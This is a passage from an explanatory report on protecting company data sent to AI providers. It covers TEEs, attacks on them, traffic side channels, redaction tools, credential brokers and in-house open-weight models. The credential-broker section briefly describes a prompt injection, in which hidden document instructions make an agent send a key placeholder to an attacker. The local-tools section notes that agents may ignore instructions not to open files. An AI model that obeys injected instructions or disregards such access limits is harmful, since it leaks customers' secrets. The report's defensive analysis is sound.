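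If the TEE reduces speed by only 7 percent, the protection could be worth its price. A company in the earlier pool pays its provider $200,000 a year and has a 2 percent yearly risk of losing secrets worth $2 million there, so its expected loss is $40,000 a year. If the provider passed on only the cost of the lost speed, the company would pay an extra $14,000 a year, and the TEE would pay for itself if it removed more than 35 percent of the risk. A provider with little protected hardware and many interested banks will probably charge more than $14,000.

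### Models that need many chips

The tests above mostly used small models on one accelerator. A model with a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A standard server holds eight, so the model must be split across at least two servers. The accelerators exchange intermediate results for every token, and somebody who could read those results might reconstruct much of the prompt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the links between accelerators out of their paper.

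Nvidia's confidential mode for a full H100 server leaves the fast links between the eight accelerators unencrypted. Nvidia instead assigns all eight to a single TEE and treats the inside of the server as safe. This protects the data from other programs, but not from a person who can open the case. Sending encrypted data between the chips through the main processor is much slower. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee et al., 2025) found that training steps on four protected accelerators took about eight times as long on average. Training moves more data than answering prompts, so this figure probably overstates the slowdown for answering prompts.

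Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the links in hardware, and the company claims nearly the same speed as without encryption. In January 2026 it announced that its Vera Rubin systems would protect a whole rack of 72 accelerators as a unit. In theory, these chips make confidential versions of the largest models practical. A customer should still ask for measurements on the model it plans to use, since a good result for an 8-billion-parameter model on one chip is weak evidence of how a model spread over 72 will perform.

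### What the WhatsApp audit found

Trail of Bits, a security firm, examined Meta's system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them serious enough to let an attacker bypass the privacy guarantees. Meta fully fixed 16 before launch and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the remaining eight, all minor or informational, and published its reasons.

Two of the serious flaws involved data that the code fingerprint didn't cover, so WhatsApp would have received a valid report even if someone had exploited them. The system loaded some settings after calculating the fingerprint, and an insider at Meta could have used them to run extra code that copied messages. The system also trusted a description of the machine's hardware. Somebody who controlled the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines on a server, could have added a false device to that description and given it access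 to protected memory.

Only an attacker who had already compromised old firmware could exploit a third flaw. WhatsApp checked the chip's security updates but accepted the version number the firmware supplied, which compromised firmware could falsify. The fix was to read the number from AMD's signed certificate instead.

Trail of Bits regards these as mistakes in building and deploying the system, not flaws in the idea of a TEE. That is fair but only partly reassuring, because the firm also expects other companies to make the same mistakes, and few have engineers like Meta's or publish an audit. A business choosing between confidential services should count a public report with a long list of fixed flaws strongly in a provider's favor, since a provider that has never published one probably has similar flaws that nobody has listed.

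### Attackers in the data centre

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that each require physical access to a server and considerable control over its software.

In Battering RAM, a team led by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used a device that cost about $50 to defeat protections in Intel and AMD processors that use an older type of memory. An attacker needs only brief access to the machine to install the device. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to recover an Intel processor's attestation key. TEE.fail, from a group including researchers at the same two universities, extended these attacks to current memory and to the Intel and AMD technologies that most confidential cloud services use. The group also showed that a stolen key could make an Nvidia accelerator appear protected when it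 wasn't.

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can do more damage than one who can see inside a single server, because they can sign reports for a fake TEE anywhere. A customer's software will accept those reports unless it also checks that the specific chip belongs to the provider. Trail of Bits had already raised this problem with Meta, which restricted which processors to trust and published the identities of its approved machines in an outside log.

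Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable for a company worried about a hacker overseas, but it is a bigger problem for one that wants protection from its provider, because the provider or its landlord owns the building. Guards, cameras and locked cages don't help if the customer distrusts the people who control them. A state could also recruit a data-centre technician or, in its own territory, enter the building with an order.

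The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, describes the aim as making such access uneconomic rather than impossible. The price of the equipment is no obstacle, so the deterrent has to be the difficulty of reaching the right machine unnoticed. Apple tries to increase that difficulty by preventing anyone from steering a chosen user's requests to a particular server. This works less well for agents, which make many requests. Suppose a provider spreads requests at random over 1,000 servers and an attacker controls one of them. A single request has a 0.1 percent chance of reaching that server, but an agent that makes 50 requests has about a 5 percent chance of reaching it at least once, and a late request contains nearly everything the agent has read.

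### What the traffic gives away

Someone who can only watch the network can still learn something about an encrypted conversation. Models usually send their answers a few words at a time, and the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces vary with the text. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, an attack that uses these patterns to guess a conversation's topic. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network would have enough access to attempt it.

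The researchers tested 28 models with one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, hidden among unrelated conversations. They estimated that for many of the models, an observer could flag 5 to 20 percent of the conversations on that topic without a false alarm, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about it. The attack doesn't recover the text, so it wouldn't expose source code or an access key. But the topic alone might be useful to an observer, for example if a company's lawyers had started asking about bankruptcy.

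A TEE doesn't prevent this leak, which occurs in the traffic outside it. Providers can add random padding or send words in larger groups, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral added padding after the researchers warned them. Padding uses more bandwidth and grouping makes answers appear less smoothly, but these are modest drawbacks for confidential work.

### What stays outside the TEE

The protection ends when data leaves the TEE, so search companies and the owners of MCP servers can still read whatever the agent sends them. An agent that runs commands on the provider's machines needs a second TEE for that work, or the files it opens will be on an ordinary server.

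The provider also still knows who its customer is. Apple and Meta can hide which user sent a request, but a provider that bills a business by the token has to count that business's tokens. Usage statistics therefore stay as visible as before. Confidential computing protects the startup's standing instructions from a curious product manager much better than it hides the growth of the startup's market.

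Customers also have to trust the code, which the provider normally writes. Even code written in good faith can have bugs that let a carefully made input take over the program. Misuse checks such as Private Safety Processing add more code that reads the prompt. Updates raise the same approval problem as they do for attested safety checks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that an attacker could bring back a retired program with a known flaw if it is still allowed to use the decryption keys. The customer's software therefore has to reject old fingerprints as well as unknown ones.

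If the customer keeps its encryption keys in a cloud company's key service and allows only the TEE to use them, anyone who can edit that permission can decrypt the data. An attacker with the customer's administrator password could therefore do so without defeating the hardware. Creating the keys inside the TEE avoids this problem but makes it harder to recover data when a machine restarts.

Finally, a TEE's protection depends on the chip maker. AMD, Intel or Nvidia could issue a certificate for a processor with a hidden weakness, by mistake, through an attack on its suppliers or under a government order. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* puts hardware makers first among those whom users still have to trust, along with network operators and abuse monitoring systems. For most companies, trusting the chip maker rather than the provider is a real improvement, since the chip maker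 doesn't run the service and has little interest in their prompts. But all three chip makers are American, so a French ministry using a TEE might still worry about American law.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware with readable text. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the customer can decrypt. The provider could run the model on an ordinary server, and an attacker who copied all its memory would learn nothing about the prompt.

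The calculations are far slower, however. Moon and colleagues' *THOR* (2024) took about ten minutes on one accelerator to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a 2018 model with 110 million parameters, a task that normally takes milliseconds. *Cachemir* (2026) describes a faster method for models that write text, but it still needs just under 100 seconds per token with an 8-billion-parameter model. A 300-token answer, about the length of a short email, would take around eight hours. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a model of that size produced more than 100 tokens a second inside a TEE. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged homomorphic encryption too immature for AI services, and it still is for anything like a coding agent. It may sooner suit small, fixed tasks where a customer can wait a few minutes for one number, such as scoring a medical record with a simple model.

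## Sending less, and running models in-house

Homomorphic encryption is still too slow for everyday work, but companies can already withhold some secrets from the provider by leaving them out of prompts, or withhold all of them by running a model themselves.

### Removing names and keys

Redaction means replacing the sensitive parts of a text before it leaves the company. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes how this works. Suppose a support employee at the payments company wants help answering an email from a customer, Maria Lopez. A program on the employee's laptop replaces her name with [PERSON_1] and her card number with [ACCOUNT_1], and records both replacements in a table that stays on the laptop. The model drafts a reply to [PERSON_1], and the program puts the name back. The provider never receives the name but may be able to work it out, for example if the email mentions that [PERSON_1]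 won last year's Boston Marathon.

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free open-weight model that finds the text to replace. It can run on a laptop or in a web browser. It looks for names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords and keys. OpenAI (2026) published its own test results, and Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the model independently:

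| Test | Tester | Share of sensitive text caught | Share of catches that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details in artificial documents, six languages | OpenAI | 98% | 94% |
| Passwords and keys in program code | OpenAI | 96.5% | 75% |
| Passwords and keys just after a clue to what they are | OpenAI | 71% | 99% |
| Passwords and keys with no clue | OpenAI | 36% | 100% |
| Personal details in artificial medical questions | Uppala | 82% | 32% |

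The 32 percent is partly a quirk of the test, which counts only details about the person asking the question. The 36 percent is more worrying, because developers do paste bare keys into chats. OpenAI also warns that the filter can miss new key formats, patterns specific to one project, and keys split by other text.

Even a filter with a 96.5 percent chance of catching each key has about a 51 percent chance of missing at least one in a project that contains 20. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) found in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* that Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6 percent of police reports. Their own redaction tool did much better in the comparison, but it sends the reports to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI runs. That tool suits a prosecutor who wants to hide suspects' names from colleagues, but not a company that wants to hide names from OpenAI.

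*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) also found that the leading models redact better than the small ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the leading models averaged 0.71 and Privacy Filter scored 0.58. The filter scored only 0.23 on logs, which coding agents read all the time. A company can train the filter on its own documents. In one of OpenAI's tests, this kind of training raised the filter's score from 54 to 96 percent. To protect its own keys, the company can use a program that blocks any prompt containing a key from its list, so it doesn't need to rely on a model's guess.

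### A design without names

Redaction does as little for a business secret as de-identification does. Suppose an engineer at a battery maker asks a model about this passage from a design document:

> Lena Fischer (lena.fischer@example.com) found that baking the cathode powder at 740°C for nine hours instead of twelve raises battery life from 900 charges to 1,400.

A perfect filter would send this:

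> [PERSON] ([EMAIL]) found that baking the cathode powder at 740°C for nine hours instead of twelve raises battery life from 900 charges to 1,400.

A rival could use the second version just as well as the first. The filter is working as OpenAI designed it, which is to keep context that isn't closely linked to a person. The customer could also hide the temperature and the times, but then the model couldn't help explain why the battery lasts longer.

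The engineer could ask a more general question, such as how baking time affects cathode powder, but the answer would be more general too. A better option for data analysis is to have the model write a program using invented figures, which the engineer can then run on the real ones without sending the results back. This doesn't work for a bug that appears only in the company's real code.

### Keeping keys away from the model

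Unlike a design, a key can usually stay out of the prompt, because the model doesn't need to know it to do the work. The simplest precaution is to use keys that expire quickly. When the developer's coding agent starts a task, the company's login system can issue a key that works for 15 minutes and opens only the test database. If a provider's log keeps the key for 30 days, the key is useless for nearly all of that time. A 15-minute key would also have expired long before Notion's customers heard about the Fireworks theft. But a thief who is watching live can still use a short-lived key, and the system that issues the keys needs good protection too.

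A credential broker goes further by using the key on the agent's behalf. This is a program on the customer's side that works as follows:

1. The model asks to run a query on the test database, and the request contains a placeholder instead of a key.
2. The broker checks that the agent may run this kind of query on this database.
3. It replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the query.
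4. It removes any copy of the key from the result and passes the rest to the agent.

The check in the second step has to cover the destination. Otherwise, instructions hidden in a document could make the agent send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the broker would fill in the key. A broker also can't stop an agent from misusing its permitted access. If the agent is allowed to read refund records, those records still go to the provider as part of the result. Because the broker holds many keys in one place, the company has to guard it closely.

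### Running the tools locally

Customers can also choose where an agent's tools run. If they run on the provider's servers, the provider needs a copy of the files and often a key to other systems. Running them on the customer's machines means the provider needs only the output that the model reads, which the customer can shorten first. For example, if a test run prints 10,000 lines, a small program could send only the name of the failed test and the 30 lines around the error, about 0.3 percent of the text. The difference in text sent grows each time the agent resends the conversation.

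The company can also block the agent from opening configuration files and the Git history. The operating system should enforce this, since an agent may ignore an instruction not to open them. The agent's software could still send more than the model needs, as ZCode's did, so the company should also watch the volume of outgoing data. A daily limit of 100MB per developer would have stopped most of the 5GB upload in the Grok Build test.

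### Hiding who is asking

Another approach, which its developers call unlinkable inference, lets the provider read the prompt but hides which customer sent it. The simplest version is a proxy, a company that removes many customers' names and internet addresses and forwards their prompts under its own account. The customer then has to trust the proxy, which knows who sent what.

Blind signatures can remove that link too. *LLM-Tor*, a small project, uses them to separate payments from prompts. The customer's software creates a random token, disguises it mathematically, and sends it to the service with a payment. The service signs the disguised token. The software then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a token the service has never seen. Later, the customer sends the token with a prompt over Tor, a network that hides internet addresses. The service can verify its own signature,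 but it can't tell which payment the token came from.

The provider still receives the whole prompt, which may reveal its author. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tried to match anonymous conversations with earlier ones by known authors. Among about 30 developers who used coding agents, they correctly matched at least one conversation for 50 to 75 percent, while misidentifying no more than 10 percent of strangers. They had already removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names. Using software to rewrite the prompts in a different style gave little extra protection. Among users of ordinary chats, the success rate was at most about 10 percent. The sample of developers was small, but a company's code would probably be easier to recognise than an individual's, because it often contains the company's name.

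Unlinkable inference can hide how heavily a firm uses AI, and makes one customer's prompts harder for a court or a curious employee to look up. But it doesn't protect the battery design, which is just as useful to a rival who doesn't know where it came from. The customer may also lose the protection of a business contract, because the provider's contract is with the proxy.

### Cloud companies and multiple providers

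Buying a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft makes most sense for a company that already keeps its files there. If Amazon stores the payments company's code, sending the same code to a model on Amazon Bedrock doesn't have to give another company a copy. It still creates new copies inside Amazon, and the customer has to trust Amazon's staff and security instead of the model maker's. The big cloud companies also compete with many of their customers. For some of their products, the model's maker still receives some of the data.

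Splitting work between providers limits what each can learn. A provider that sees a company's code but not its sales plans would find it harder to predict a product launch. But splitting doesn't reduce the expected loss from theft. If the company gives half its secrets to each of two providers, and each has a 2 percent yearly risk of theft, each theft would do half as much damage, but thefts would be about twice as likely. In practice the halves overlap, because agents need much of the same background for different tasks. If each provider ends up with 70 percent of the secrets, the expected loss is 40 percent higher than with one provider. If four providers hold the same key, the yearly risk of its theft is almost 8 percent.

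Companies that use several providers often send every request through a gateway, a program that chooses a model for each one. The gateway receives all the data that the company was trying to split among the providers. LiteLLM, the library that criminals infected in March 2026, is widely used as a gateway.

### Running an open-weight model

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to send its prompts to anyone. No AI provider can then lose them, read them or use them to build a rival product, and a court that wants them has to ask the company. Z.ai makes GLM-5.3, one of the best open-weight models, but a company can run it in-house without giving Z.ai its prompts.

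However, customers can use an open-weight model without downloading its weights, by sending their data to a company that hosts it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one such company, Fireworks, alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Its customers have replaced one outside provider with another, and some of them lost data in October.

An in-house model also brings new risks. Somebody has to install security updates, watch for intruders and fix the system at night. The company's own administrators may be able to read what the legal department or the chief executive asks the model, which could be more awkward than having a stranger at OpenAI read it. Running a model in-house avoids the added risk of theft at a provider, but badly defended servers could easily add just as much. An agent's web searches and connections to outside tools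 still send data outside the company.

### The capability gap

Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the scores of earlier closed models. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. A company that was happy with the best closed model at the start of September could get roughly the same ability from Kimi three months later.

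The gap depends on the task. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported on tests by the research group Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. A company that wants to find flaws in its code before attackers do might reasonably insist on a closed model. For routine work, a three-month gap hardly matters. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that either kind of model can handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but Cloutier and colleagues also consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of much of the coding work that made Anthropic's fortune.

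### What it costs

Mozilla also compared list prices in August 2026. An open-weight model that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a general index cost 30 percent as much. These are prices from outside hosts. To run a model with a terabyte of weights itself, a company needs two servers with eight accelerators each. Suppose each accelerator costs $25,000 a year, including its share of the server, power and space, and three engineers cost $200,000 each. The total is $1 million a year. Suppose also that the two servers can do work that would cost $2 million at Fable 5's price, and that a company with five times as much work needs ten servers and five engineers:

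| Yearly cost with Fable 5 | Open-weight model at an outside host | Open-weight model in-house |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $60,000 | $1 million |
| $2 million | $600,000 | $1 million |
| $10 million | $3 million | $3 million |

Only the 30 percent comes from published prices, so a company should use its own figures for the rest. The result depends heavily on how busy the servers are, because an idle accelerator costs nearly as much as a working one. A weaker model may also need more attempts at a task, which would reduce the saving.

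For the company that spends $200,000, running a large model in-house costs $800,000 a year more than using Fable 5. With a 2 percent risk of theft at the provider, the extra cost is worth paying only if the secrets the company sends are worth more than $40 million. It could protect its few most sensitive tasks more cheaply by running a smaller model on a single machine. The company that spends $2 million would save money by replacing Fable 5 with a large model run in-house, but it would save more by using an outside host. Running the model in-house to keep its prompts away from the host would cost an extra $400,000 a year.

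### Companies that have changed course

Several large companies restricted their use of Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule in June 2026, The Information reported that September in *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use*. *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用*, by 李, relays the details. Nvidia kept Fable for less sensitive work, such as open-source software, and used its own Nemotron models to monitor its supply chain. Palantir stopped offering Fable to its customers and demanded an irrevocable promise of zero data retention (ZDR) from Anthropic. Booz Allen Hamilton, a defence and technology consultancy, banned Fable from work on its proprietary security software.

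An American electricity company dropped plans to test Fable on its core power infrastructure because Anthropic wouldn't make zero data retention irrevocable, but it still used Anthropic's products in finance and personnel. Northrop Grumman, which makes military aircraft, had long run open-weight models on servers with no internet connection.

Nvidia and Palantir could both benefit from such worries, since Nvidia sells the chips that in-house models run on and Palantir sells software for controlling those models. The electricity company is better evidence, because it had no obvious product to promote and gave up a test it had wanted to run. Anthropic has since launched its system for storing the records with the customer, which may satisfy some of these companies, but not those that want an irrevocable promise, because Anthropic kept the right to withdraw that option.

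Forlini describes a wider move towards "sovereign AI", a term that used to refer mainly to governments. Companies now use it to mean controlling their own AI, which can involve owning the chips, building a private cloud or running open-weight models. One adviser she interviewed, Rob Gregory of the security firm Optiv, warned that companies doing this would be "trading control for responsibility". Her evidence is mostly interviews with advisers and technology firms, so it shows that companies are discussing the idea but not how many have acted on it.

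Most of the companies in the September report kept using outside models but sorted their work by sensitivity, which costs much less than moving everything in-house. The drugmaker Novo Nordisk, for example, lets staff use Claude for public and general material but forbids them to enter proprietary data. Such a rule depends on employees recognising what is sensitive. When Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 people to redact documents, the participants agreed with the researchers on 89 percent of the clearly sensitive details but only 48 percent of those whose sensitivity depended on context.
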